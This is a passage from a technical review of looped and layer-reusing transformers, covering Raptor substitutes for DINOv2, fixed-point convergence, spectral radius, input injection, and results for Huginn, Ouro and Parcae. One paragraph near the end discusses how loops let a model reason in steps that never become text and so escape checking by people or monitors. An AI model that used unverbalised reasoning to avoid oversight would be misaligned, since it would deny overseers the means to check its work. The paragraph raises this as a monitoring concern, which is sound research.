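| Smaller DINOv2 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |

The classification test trains a linear classifier on the model's output without changing the model. A Raptor with two blocks recovered 96% of DINOv2's accuracy, and one with three blocks recovered 98%. Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel. The last column measures errors in estimating distances from the camera, so lower is better. On these last two tasks, every Raptor did worse than the smaller DINOv2 model.

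The internal states also matched only approximately. Their cosine similarity was mostly above 0.7, which still allows angles of up to about 45 degrees. The hypothesis therefore holds well for classification accuracy, but it holds for the states themselves only with a generous tolerance.

### Swaps and the effect of training

Jacobs and colleagues also replaced one to three layers of DINOv2 with copies of other layers from the same model. Accuracy stayed high when the replacement came from the same phase and fell sharply when it came from a different phase. This is stronger evidence than the results of reordering neighbouring layers, because the replacement has to perform the missing layer's function. However, layers within a phase are also closer together, so comparing replacements from equally distant layers inside and outside the phase would help to distinguish separate phases from a gradual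 change.

Stochastic depth, a training method that randomly skips layers, made the phases easier to reproduce. In small vision transformers, more frequent skipping made the states at different layers more similar and the Raptors more accurate. The researchers excluded the highest skipping rates because training became erratic at those rates. Skipping plausibly makes layers more interchangeable because a layer whose neighbours may be missing must learn to work with states from several depths.

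But untrained networks were even easier to reproduce than trained ones, so a good substitute can reflect the architecture alone, without any learned reuse. In a separate experiment, reproduction became less accurate once a network began to overfit its training images.

### Convergence or just longer vectors?

Jacobs and colleagues then studied the trajectories of a larger DINOv2 model. The norm of the states grew with depth, so they looked only at direction. The cosine similarity between a token's direction at each layer and its final direction followed an S-shaped curve that approached 1 in the late layers, and images of the same class ended in similar directions. They interpreted the regions where these directions ended as "angular attractors".

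The cosine has to reach 1 at the last layer, because the current direction is then the final direction. The shape of the curve is more informative, since mutually perpendicular updates of equal size would make it rise quickly and then level off instead of forming an S. The grouping by class could also result from successful classification, without any attraction between nearby states.

After a small disturbance, the state tended to turn back towards its original path, which Jacobs and colleagues call self-correction. But growth in the state's length can produce the same effect. If the state grows tenfold in the same direction and a small disturbance stays unchanged, the angle between the disturbed and original states falls to about a tenth of its earlier value, even though no layer has corrected the disturbance.

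Other findings don't depend on the idea of an attractor. In the final phase, the updates lay mostly in about six directions, and the image patches increasingly moved together. The class token turned sharply near the end, while the patches moved more steadily. A model that treats the layers as one repeated rule would have to reproduce these differences.

### What a trained substitute can prove

Raptor shows that a few blocks can approximate the states of DINOv2, but not that the original layers repeat a computation. Two rules can give the same output for every state they normally receive and still respond differently to a disturbance. At x = 1, for example, layer A and a layer that does nothing both give 1, but only A would bring a disturbed state back. Researchers would also have to compare how the substitute and the original respond to disturbances before applying a claim about attractors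 in one to the other.

Raptor is also not fully autonomous, because a small network inside each block uses the layer number to rescale the updates and the block's output. During development, adding this network raised the three-block version's accuracy from 72.7% to 75.2%, so most of the accuracy at that stage didn't depend on it.

Even a block with identical weights at every step can do different jobs, because its input changes. In *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a model that repeats one block 12 times. It reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a standard model with 12 separate layers. Attention to the main object was strongest around the middle steps. Classification accuracy rose sharply only after about six steps and kept improving as that attention weakened. In a narrower model,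 sharing one block reduced accuracy from 78.2% to 68.1%.

Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, replaced DINOv2 with one repeated block whose MLP weights vary smoothly with depth. They trained it only to match DINOv2's final output, and it reached 83.9% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for DINOv2. With the same MLP weights at every step, accuracy was 79.4%. Because the training never compared intermediate states, the similar accuracy is no evidence that the two models compute their outputs in the same way.

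### Do language models reuse their layers?

The evidence for language models is weaker. Lad and colleagues found blocks of similar states in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, but similar states don't establish that the layers share a rule. Simply repeating layers usually hurts pretrained language models, and Sukthanker and Cameron note that every successful conversion into a looped model so far has required training on tens of billions of tokens. Training on that scale could create the ability to reuse layers instead of revealing an existing one.

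To follow the vision experiments more closely, researchers could train a few repeated blocks to match a language model's states at every layer. They could then swap the original layers within and between the proposed phases to test whether the phases exist in the model itself. The results could differ from those for vision, partly because large language models are usually trained without stochastic depth.

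### When one vector is not the whole state

Some newer designs change what the state contains. Hyper-connections keep several residual streams for each token, and each layer has learned weights that combine the streams and distribute the layer's output among them. The state at each depth includes all the streams of all the tokens. Two tokens could have the same vector in one stream and still develop differently because their other streams differ.

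The momentum version of a transformer built by Zimin and colleagues has a similar property. Suppose a layer moves a number by half its previous step. A number that has just gone from 1 to 2 moves to 2.5, while one that has gone from 3 to 2 moves to 1.5. The next value depends on both the current value and the previous step, so the state must include both to determine it.

With attention over depth, a layer can read selectively and directly from the outputs of earlier layers. The state must then include every earlier output that a later layer might still use, so it can grow with each layer. A disturbance could disappear from the current vector and return later if, for example, layer 20 reads layer 3's output. A test of whether such a model contracts would therefore have to include these stored outputs when measuring the distance between two states.

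## When do repeated layers settle to a fixed point?

A looped transformer applies the same group of layers repeatedly, so for a given text it updates its state by the same rule at every loop. Because we can run as many loops as we like, it makes sense to ask whether the state settles to a fixed point. It does in some trained models and not in others, depending partly on their architecture and partly on their training.

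### The parts of a looped transformer

Many recent designs follow Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained on 800 billion tokens. Two opening layers turn the text x into a vector e for each token. A group of four layers then repeatedly updates a second vector, the state s, which starts as random numbers. After the last loop, two closing layers turn the state into a prediction p:

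e = P(x)

s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)), for i = 1 to r

p = C(s(r))

With r = 32 loops, Huginn's eight layers give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132.

Huginn feeds the vector e into every loop, which is known as input injection. It concatenates e and s, multiplies them by a learned matrix to return to the original width, and passes the result through the four layers. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent on a function that depends on data, where every step must use the data again. Since e stays constant during the loops, the system is still autonomous in the sense used so far.

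*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) traces the idea of repeating layers to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which applied one layer repeatedly and could stop at a different time for each token. Bai, Kolter and Koltun noticed in *Deep Equilibrium Models* (2019) that the states of such models tended to converge, and proposed computing the end point directly. Huginn returned to applying layers repeatedly instead.

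Three later models differ from Huginn in ways that matter for settling. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains Ouro, which repeats its whole stack of layers four times and has no input injection. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish, Li and colleagues, 2025) converts existing models, including Llama 3.2 1B, into looped ones. It uses early layers for the opening and later layers for the loop and the closing, drops the layers in between, and trains the result further. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) presents a looped model designed to keep its state from growing out of control.

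### Solving for the fixed point directly

A deep equilibrium model doesn't need to run its loop until the state stops changing. If f is the repeated layer, the fixed point z* satisfies f(z*; x) = z*, so it is a root of

g(z) = f(z; x) − z

Newton's method looks for a root of g by following the tangent line at the current guess to where it crosses zero. For the rule 0.5z + 1, g(z) is the rule's output minus its input, or 1 − 0.5z. Because this is a straight line, Newton's method goes from 10 to the fixed point, 2, in one step, while each application of the rule only halves the distance to 2.

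For a transformer, each Newton step would require inverting a huge Jacobian. Bai and colleagues used Broyden's method, which builds up an approximate inverse from how g changes between guesses. The method stops when g is close enough to zero or after a set number of steps.

Training is also cheaper, because the gradient depends only on the fixed point and not on the path to it. If J is the Jacobian of f at the fixed point and θ stands for the weights, then

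dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ

If repeating f converges, the inverse (I − J)⁻¹ equals I + J + J² + …, where each term is one loop's contribution, starting from the last loop. The model doesn't need to store intermediate states, which helped Bai and colleagues reduce memory use by up to 88%.

Huginn's training uses a related shortcut, computing gradients through only the last eight loops. If J were the number 0.5, this would leave out 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of the total.

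Solving for a fixed point doesn't show that repeated layers would settle there. Newton's method finds the fixed point of the map z ↦ 1.5z − 1, but applying the map repeatedly moves every other state away from that point. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) points out that, in general, a fixed point may not exist or may not be unique.

### The simplest loop with input injection

The basic condition for settling is visible in a loop with a single number as its state:

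x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·e

Here a is the share of the old state kept in each loop, and b·e is what the input adds. Suppose b·e is 1 and x starts at 0. With a = 0.5, this is the earlier rule 0.5x + 1, which settles at 2. With a = 1, the state goes to 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. In general, if a is between −1 and 1, the state settles at b·e/(1 − a). Settling can take more loops than the model has. With a = 0.9, the limit is 10, but the state has reached only 5.7 after eight loops.

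Prairie and colleagues write the update of a looped transformer in a similar form:

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + N(h(t), e)

A and B are matrices, and N contains everything that attention and the MLPs add. Without N, the state settles for every input and every starting point only if the spectral radius of A is below 1. Adding the input directly to the state makes A the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. Huginn's injection method leaves A unconstrained during training, so its spectral radius can be 1 or greater.

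The paper often calls this quantity, the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, the "spectral norm". That term usually means the largest singular value, which can be much larger in a non-normal matrix. Parcae avoids the problem by making A diagonal, with entries

exp(−Δ exp(v))

where Δ is a positive step size and v is a learned number. Whatever v is, the entry lies between 0 and 1, so the radius and the norm are the same. With Δ = 0.5 and v = 0, for example, it is 0.61.

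In a Huginn-style model without normalisation of the stream, training runs that diverged had learned an A with a spectral radius of at least 1, while in the others the radius stayed below 1. This alone doesn't show that the radius caused the divergence, because a high learning rate could have caused both. But constraining A was enough to make a diverging 140-million-parameter model train successfully. Prairie and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.001. Parcae, the constrained model, trained at all five, whereas the unconstrained model trained only at the lowest.

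### What the condition leaves out

The spectral radius of A doesn't determine whether the full loop settles, because N also depends on the state. For example, the linear part of the rule x + 0.5 − 0.5x³ has a = 1, but a state that starts at 0 moves to 0.5, 0.94, 1.03 and 0.99, and settles at 1. The rule 0.5x − 2 tanh(x) has a = 0.5, but its states end up alternating between about 1.03 and −1.03 unless they reach exactly 0.

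Near a fixed point, the correct test is whether the Jacobian of the whole loop has a spectral radius below 1. For a loop of one layer, Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, writes this Jacobian as

J = (I + J_MLP)(I + J_att) A

where J_att and J_MLP are the Jacobians of what attention and the MLP add. A small A helps because it leaves more room for the other two factors to amplify.

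The condition on A is better at ruling out runaway growth than at guaranteeing a fixed point. In Parcae, each half-layer normalises its input, so it can add only a limited amount, however large the state becomes. If A also shrinks the old state by a fixed factor at every loop, the state must stay bounded, but it could still cycle instead of settling.

In Huginn and Ouro, the separation into A, B and N does not hold because these models normalise the residual stream itself. Suppose each loop adds a vector e of length 1 to the state and then rescales the result to length 1. The rescaling stops the state from growing forever. A state that starts at 90 degrees to e moves to 45, 22.5 and then 11.25 degrees from it, so it settles at e even though A is the identity matrix.

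### Four models over 128 loops

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, tested whether trained models settle. They ran four of them for 128 loops on 256 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. After each loop r, they measured how far the output of each repeated layer l was from its output in the last loop:

‖h(l, r) − h(l, 128)‖

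| Model | Opening, repeated and closing layers | Input injection | Loops in training | Normalises the stream | Settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | Yes | 32 on average | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | Yes | 32 on average | No | Yes |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | Yes | 8 on average | No | Yes |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | No | 4 | Yes | No |

This distance has to reach zero at loop 128, so the useful measure is how early it becomes small. It fell quickly in Huginn, Llama and Parcae, but Ouro's state kept drifting. The steps between Ouro's successive loops did become small, but that doesn't guarantee that the state converges. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, yet their sum grows without bound.

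Ouro also differs from the other three in several ways. To separate the effects of architecture from those of training, Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights, using different arrangements of normalisation, with and without input injection. None of the models without injection were stable. With injection, most arrangements were stable, but Ouro's was not.

In one of the models without injection, the state grew without limit. Each new update therefore turned it less, as happens in ordinary transformers, so the state seemed to converge when only its direction was measured.

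Training had not pushed the spectral radius of A above 1 in the models where A could be measured. Among the retrofitted models, it was 0.48 for Llama, 0.45 for TinyLlama and 0.52 for OLMo 2. A value of 0.24 is also reported for Huginn, with the caveat that the linear analysis doesn't apply there. Random weights already tend to give a radius below 1. With Xavier initialisation, a common way of choosing them, the radius of a large injection matrix starts at about 0.82.

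### A fixed point for every layer

When a loop settles, the state still changes from layer to layer within it. In the earlier example of two alternating layers, the state is −1/3 before one layer and 1/3 before the other. Each value is a fixed point of the whole loop if the loop starts at that layer.

Suppose that applying B₁ and then B₂ returns x* to itself, and let y* = B₁(x*). Applying B₂ to y* gives x*, and applying B₁ to that gives y* again, so y* is a fixed point of the loop that starts with B₂. Similarly, in a loop of any number of layers, each layer's output is a fixed point of the loop that starts with the next layer. Blayney and colleagues found that, in the models that settled, each layer's output approached its own fixed point and the state followed the same closed path in every loop.

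Once the states stop changing, the attention patterns must stop changing too, because every loop uses the same weights. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 when all of it falls on one token to 1 when every available token gets an equal share. The spread varied from layer to layer, and the same pattern of variation recurred in every loop.

They compared these profiles with those of ordinary transformers, which go through their "stages of inference" only once. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, which inherited its layers from the model it was compared with. Parcae's correlation of 0.81 with a version of itself trained with a single loop is more telling, because Parcae was trained from scratch. The correlation with Llama was 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn.

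Blayney and colleagues suggest that Huginn lacks these stages because normalising the stream prevents massive activations. In support of this, they found that the retrofitted Llama's profile no longer resembled an ordinary model's when they removed the output of the MLP that creates its massive activations.

A looped model can repeat the same stages in each loop without reaching a fixed point. Ouro's attention patterns stayed similar from one loop to the next over the first eight, while its state drifted. In much later loops, its profile moved well away from the one it had learned.

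### Setting the spectral radius by hand

The most direct evidence that the spectral radius matters comes from an experiment by Blayney and colleagues. They set the spectral radius by replacing the matrix A in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single number ρ, and trained versions with ρ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The number of loops varied during training, averaging 8 and reaching at most 16.

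If only ρ multiplies the old state, the linear part of the loop settles at Be/(1 − ρ), which is 1.33Be for ρ = 0.25, 2Be for ρ = 0.5 and 4Be for ρ = 0.75. It has no limit for ρ = 1. In the trained models with ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the attention profile drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the number of loops seen in training. With ρ = 0.25, the attention profile stayed close to its loop 16 form through loop 128.

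The models in this experiment differed only in ρ, so it gives much stronger evidence that ρ plays a causal role than the comparison of four separately trained models does. But it used small models that don't normalise their streams, so it can't explain why Huginn settles.

### Why the input has to return

Labovich gives a more general argument for input injection. He calls a looped network "autonomous" only if it has no input injection. This is narrower than the meaning used so far, which includes systems with a constant injected input.

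Without injection, the input can affect the result only by setting the starting state. A fixed point must satisfy f(x) − x = 0, which gives one equation for each number in the state. These equations usually have isolated solutions, just as two lines in a plane usually cross at a single point. Labovich proves that the fixed points are isolated for almost every choice of weights. If normalisation also keeps the state within a bounded region, the number of fixed points is finite.

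The weights then determine the fixed points, and the input only affects which one is reached. For example, the earlier rule 1.5x − 0.5x³ takes every start between 0 and 1 to 1 and every start between −1 and 0 to −1, so the result depends only on the sign of the starting value. In contrast, the rule 0.5x + e has a fixed point at 2e, which changes smoothly with e.

In principle, this limit need not be severe. Texts of a given length are also finite in number, and a state space with thousands of dimensions could contain enough isolated fixed points to tell a huge number of them apart. Learning to use these fixed points may be harder. Near an attracting fixed point, the effect of a small change in the starting state shrinks exponentially with the number of loops, so training receives almost no signal about how the input should affect the result. With injection, the effect of a small change in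 the input approaches a finite value that need not be zero, given by the same kind of inverse that appears in deep equilibrium models.

One exception to the argument is the transformer that von Oswald and colleagues constructed to perform gradient descent. Its layers never change the part of the state that contains the inputs, so the state always carries a copy of them. A simple version is the rule that turns (x, c) into (0.5x + c, c), which has a fixed point at x = 2c for every c. But if training made the second entry 0.99c instead of c, every state would shrink toward zero. About 90% of c would remain after ten loops, and about 28% after 128. A model without injection can therefore work well for a few loops even if it has no useful fixed point.

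Labovich tested small models on chess, sudoku and running sums of bits. Labovich trained the models for sums on strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 512. No model without injection solved any of the long strings, while the best models with injection solved them almost perfectly. On sudoku and chess, models without injection had some success but did worse on hard problems than the best models with it. Normalising the state after each step also helped. In the sudoku models whose states converged, the spectral radius of the whole loop was always below 1, and it rose substantially when Labovich left the normalisation out of the calculation.

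In one looped language model, the injected input strongly controlled the state. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), the model processed one prompt for several loops and then received the injected vectors of another prompt that differed by one word. The output changed to the second prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came after 12 of 16 loops. The new answer ranked first or nearly first within about four loops of the swap. A state near an attracting fixed point should behave this way when the fixed point moves. Under the rule 0.5x + e, for example, the distance to the new fixed point shrinks to about 6% of its initial value after four loops.

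### The effect of training

Input injection doesn't guarantee that a trained model settles. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Huginn-style models with input injection for exactly five loops. Running the trained models for 64 loops raised perplexity by more than 25% if training had computed gradients through all five loops, but by at most 2% if it had computed them through only the last two.

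A likely explanation is that when gradients flow through every loop, training can tune the early loops to prepare the state for the fifth, regardless of what later loops do to it. When gradients flow through only the last two loops, training has to make those loops improve whatever state they receive. Varying the number of loops also discourages drift, because the model has to predict well at many depths. Ouro's training used neither method, so its drift may be due as much to training as to the missing injection.

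Geiping and colleagues' two failed attempts to train Huginn show that a loop can settle without being useful. In the first, the states of all tokens became almost identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the incoming state, so its predictions were equally good after one loop and after 32. This second failure corresponds to a = 0 in the simple linear rule, where the state reaches its fixed point in one step and further loops don't change it. The successful run used a lower learning rate and normalised the stream after each half-layer.

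### Orbits and steady drifts

Even in Huginn, not every token's state approaches a single point. Geiping and colleagues plotted the trajectories of individual tokens over many loops and found two exceptions. Some states circled repeatedly through the same region, such as that of the token "3" in a mathematics problem about a three-egg omelette. Others, which they call "sliders", kept drifting in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest that the model could use this drift to count its loops, but they didn't test the idea.

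The same patterns appeared from several random starting states. An orbit that attracts nearby states is an attractor, but a steady drift is harder to classify because, over a limited number of loops, it can look like a very slow approach to a fixed point.

Blayney and colleagues searched for both patterns in all the test problems of a school mathematics benchmark. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens had states that did not reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14% when each problem was preceded by the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues used for their plots, which describes the model as a careful, thoughtful assistant. With this prompt, 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. Replacing the prompt with the same number of padding tokens gave a share of 0.05%, so its length doesn't account for the whole increase. In the retrofitted Llama, the share of tokens rounded to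 zero in every condition.

Blayney and colleagues warn that these exact percentages depend on the thresholds used to define a fixed point, which they chose by inspecting trajectories. The search compared the direction of each state with its final direction, and counted a token as settled if the cosine was at least 0.95 in 90% of the loops examined. A state could therefore circle within about 18 degrees of its final direction and still count as settled. The exceptions remained rare under the other settings they tried.

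## What do repeated layers compute, and does more repetition help?

Looped models would be most useful if they learned a procedure on easy problems and then ran it for longer on hard ones. Long addition, for example, uses the same steps for three digits as for thirty. Some small looped networks learn such procedures. In language models, the benefit of loops is harder to separate from the benefit of the extra computation they use.

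### From small mazes to large ones

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained convolutional networks that repeat one block of four layers. Each layer combines only neighbouring positions. One task was to report, at each position in a string of bits, whether the number of 1s so far was odd, so 1001 becomes 1110.

Looped networks trained on 32-bit strings with about ten loops solved 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings when run for the same number of loops. Networks of equal depth with separate weights for every layer solved 22% to 25%, with the same computation and training data but more parameters. With extra loops, the looped networks solved more than 90% of the 40-bit strings. Looped networks trained on 9×9 mazes with 20 loops solved about half of 13×13 mazes with 20 loops and more than 70% with 25.

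For each problem, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the output of the loop at which the network was most confident. This partly hides the fact that many of these networks find an answer and then lose it if they keep running. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, called this "overthinking" and made two changes to prevent it. They fed the problem back in at every loop, which is the input injection that Huginn later adopted. They also ran the network for a random number of loops during training, then trained it to start from the result and improve it in a random number of further loops, so that it couldn't rely on how many loops had passed.

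With both changes, networks trained on 32-bit strings and at most 30 loops solved 97% of 512-bit strings after about 200 loops. The original design solved none. Networks trained on 9×9 mazes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes, and 74% of 201×201 mazes after 2,000 loops. Most failed solutions to the largest mazes had a single wrong pixel. Without input injection, no network could solve the 59×59 mazes.

The long strings require extra loops. Each loop has five layers in the version with input injection, so information can travel only about five positions per loop, or 150 positions in 30 loops. The last of 512 output bits depends on the first input bit, which takes about 100 loops to reach it. An unlooped network as deep as 30 loops would therefore fail on these strings whatever it had learned. Comparing looped networks with and without the two changes is more informative.

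Bansal and colleagues also disturbed the state after 50 loops, when the network had already solved a maze. The network recovered the solution to its input maze whether they replaced the state with zeros or with the state from a different maze. The correct solution therefore behaves like an attractor, and the input determines its location.

### Loops in place of extra layers

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, asked whether repeated layers can replace separate ones. They compared each looped model with two others. One applies the same layers once, so it has the same number of parameters. The other has as many separate layers as the looped model has layer passes, so it uses the same amount of computation.

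Some tasks apparently need many steps but few different kinds of step. On sums of 32 three-digit numbers, one layer applied once got 0% right, the same layer applied 12 times got 99.6%, and 12 separate layers got 100%. Another task repeats the induction step described earlier, in which the model finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter after it. With 32 repetitions, one layer applied once got 49.0%, the same layer applied six times got 99.5%, and six separate layers got 99.6%.

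They also proved that one looped layer can reproduce any transformer with the same number of layer passes, but if the original has R different layers, the looped layer needs R times as many attention heads and an MLP roughly R times as wide. In effect, it contains all the original layers and selects one at each loop, much like adding the layer number to the state. This construction therefore saves parameters only when the original already repeats layers. Another theorem shows that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of written reasoning in m loops. Neither theorem shows that training would find such weights.

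For language, Saunshi and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens each:

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Mathematics problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 layers, once | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, twice | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
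| 4 layers, once | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 layers, six times | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

The last column covers small exercises such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". With the same number of parameters, looped models scored better on every measure but used more computation. With the same amount of computation, they were worse at predicting text and recalling facts but better at the exercises.

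The advantage on mathematics problems is less consistent than the advantage on the exercises. One variant looped only its middle layers, with the same number of parameters and layer passes as the 12-layer model applied twice. It predicted text better than that model but scored 28.3% on mathematics, slightly below the 24-layer model. On the exercises it scored 56.5%, still above the 24-layer model.

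Sharing weights completely may also be unnecessary. When Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with a strong penalty that made its successive four-layer groups similar, its perplexity barely changed, but its score rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on mathematics and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the exercises. The benefit seems to come partly from having layers that do similar things, which doesn't require reducing the number of parameters.

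### What a loop is worth at equal cost

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models of different widths at six levels of computation. Each model applied two opening layers, 16 middle layer applications and two closing layers to a token. The middle applications used 16 separate layers, eight layers looped twice, four looped four times or two looped eight times. Models with the same width and training budget used about the same amount of computation and data, and differed only in their number of parameters.

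They fitted the standard equation for how loss falls with model size and data, but replaced the number of parameters with

N_once + r^φ N_rec

Here N_once counts the parameters used once, N_rec counts those in the loop, and r is the number of loops. The exponent φ measures how much repeating a layer helps, where 0 means not at all and 1 means as much as adding a new layer. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.53. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, four layers looped four times are worth between seven and eight separate layers but take as much compute to run as 16.

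At equal computation, models with four loops had a loss 0.05 to 0.08 higher than unlooped models, or a perplexity about 5% to 8% higher. The gap was similar in a pair of models trained with about 20 times as much computation as the largest in the main set.

The value of φ depends on how the model is built and trained. It rose to 0.65 when the looped models carried two residual streams between loops, although Schwethelm and colleagues did not give the unlooped models a second stream. It fell to 0.38 when they computed gradients through only the last half of the loops. This shortcut still lowered the loss because it freed computation for training on more data. In Huang and colleagues' five-loop models, a similar shortcut kept predictions stable far beyond the number of loops used in training. Training that keeps predictions stable over extra loops may therefore make each loop less useful.

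Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent differences between looped and unlooped models on mathematics problems or reasoning exercises, so they did not reproduce the advantage Saunshi and colleagues reported. However, by a rough estimate, their largest runs used only about a quarter as much computation as Saunshi and colleagues' models, and they consider it unresolved whether looping helps reasoning.

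### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn's scores rise with the number of loops. On difficult science questions, Geiping and colleagues measured scores of 23.0% after four loops, 32.5% after eight, 34.4% after 16 and 38.2% after 32. On school mathematics problems with written reasoning, the model scored zero after one loop and 35% to 42% after 32, depending on how strictly they marked the answer's format.

These increases don't show that a problem needs 32 steps of reasoning. Huginn ran for an average of 32 loops in training, so its state after one loop may be unusable. Even on a simpler set of science questions, it scored only 47.1% after one loop, compared with 93.5% after 32.

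A better comparison is between an early version of Huginn and a model that Geiping and colleagues trained with a single pass through the repeated layers. Both had the same number of parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens of the same data, but the single-pass model used far less computation. On school mathematics, the early Huginn scored 9% to 10% and the single-pass model about 2%. On science questions, loops added 7.4 percentage points on the simpler set but only 2.2 on the difficult one, so the report by Geiping and colleagues that loops helped most on harder tasks holds for mathematics but not for these questions.

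Loops may also help a model use information in its prompt. On the difficult science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, after about 20 loops with one example, and after about 32 loops with 25 to 50 examples.

Ouro has the strongest published scores of these looped models, but its comparisons with other models are the least controlled. With four loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter version scored higher than Qwen3 4B on school mathematics (78.9% to 72.9%) and harder mathematics (82.4% to 59.6%), but lower on a broad test of knowledge (67.4% to 73.2%). The two models differ in parameters, computation and data. Ouro was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on 36 trillion, but Ouro's later training included a lot of mathematics and many worked solutions. With four loops, Ouro also uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary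 model with more than five billion parameters.

In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looped and unlooped models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but looping improved performance on tasks that combine several facts. This fits Saunshi and colleagues' finding that looping recovered less of the lost accuracy on questions answered from memory than on reasoning tasks.

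A looped model can still need a lot of compute and memory to run, even though it has fewer parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds a full pass through the shared layers, and standard software stores separate attention data for each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues reduced memory use by keeping the attention data of only four loops and overwriting the rest, with no loss in performance on a conversation test.

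### Can anyone read the steps?

If Huginn solved an arithmetic problem in steps, the intermediate results might appear in order across its loops. For (3 + 4) × 2, its state might decode to 7 after some loops and to 14 later. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) looked for such sequences while Huginn worked on arithmetic problems with instructions not to write out its reasoning. It used the logit lens and a similar method that applies Huginn's own closing layers to intermediate states.

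Neither method showed much sign of an ordered sequence of steps. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't rule one out, since the model could represent an intermediate result in a form that neither method detects. Huginn also solved far fewer school mathematics problems without written reasoning than with it, so its loops did not replace the written steps.

Loops can make a model's reasoning harder to oversee because they can carry out intermediate steps that never become text, which a person or a monitoring program could check. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes it as a feature of such methods that they don't need to put every step into words, and Geiping and colleagues hope that loops will capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to verbalise. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly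 solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Loops would give a model more room for unwritten reasoning, but this finding is not evidence that those models use them.

### A procedure that advances along the text

Small models trained on tasks with known intermediate answers show more clearly what repeated layers compute. In *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers with up to 25 million parameters to combine a list of permutations (reorderings of a few objects). At every position, the model had to give the overall reordering so far, so the correct intermediate results were known.

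Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single looped layer can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which would take five rounds for 32 permutations. The trained models used a slower method, extending the correct answers by a fixed number of positions along the list in each loop.

The speed depended on how many loops the models were trained with. Models trained with as many loops as permutations solved one new position per loop, and those trained with a quarter as many loops solved about four. Across 23 models, speed was almost exactly proportional to the number of positions per loop that training required. Zhang and colleagues also continued training a model that solved one position per loop, but gave it fewer loops, and its speed doubled.

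This accounts for the benefit of extra loops in detail. One model solved one position per loop, so on a list of 32 its expected accuracy was 25% after 8 loops, 50% after 16, 75% after 24 and 100% after 32. Its measured accuracy was 26%, 51%, 78% and 99%. On lists of 64, it followed this pattern for 32 loops but reached only 64% after 48, compared with the expected 75%.

Other models lost accuracy with more loops, which is called overthinking. One model trained with few loops got 97% of positions right after 16 loops but 78% after 48. A group of models that learned addition modulo 60 fell from 75% accuracy after 8 loops to 5% after 48.

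Zhang and colleagues tested the moving boundary by replacing the state at one position partway through a run. The resulting error spread to later positions that the model had not yet solved, but not to those it had already solved. The boundary between these two groups moved at the speed the researchers had measured earlier. This is stronger evidence for a step-by-step procedure than a lens can provide, because it shows which stored results the later steps use.

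Only one of the four models tested this way repaired damage to an already solved position. In the other three, the damage was almost always permanent, so although the answer had stopped changing, it was not an attractor like the maze solutions.

Whether a model learned the procedure also depended on its random starting point. On one group of 60 permutations, 8 of 22 training runs succeeded, although the runs differed in no other way. On the bit strings used by Schwarzschild and colleagues, two of four runs extended from 32 bits to 128, and none reached 256. The convolutional networks of Bansal and colleagues did better, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to layers that use only neighbouring positions, protecting each step from distant interference.

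### Beyond the trained number of loops

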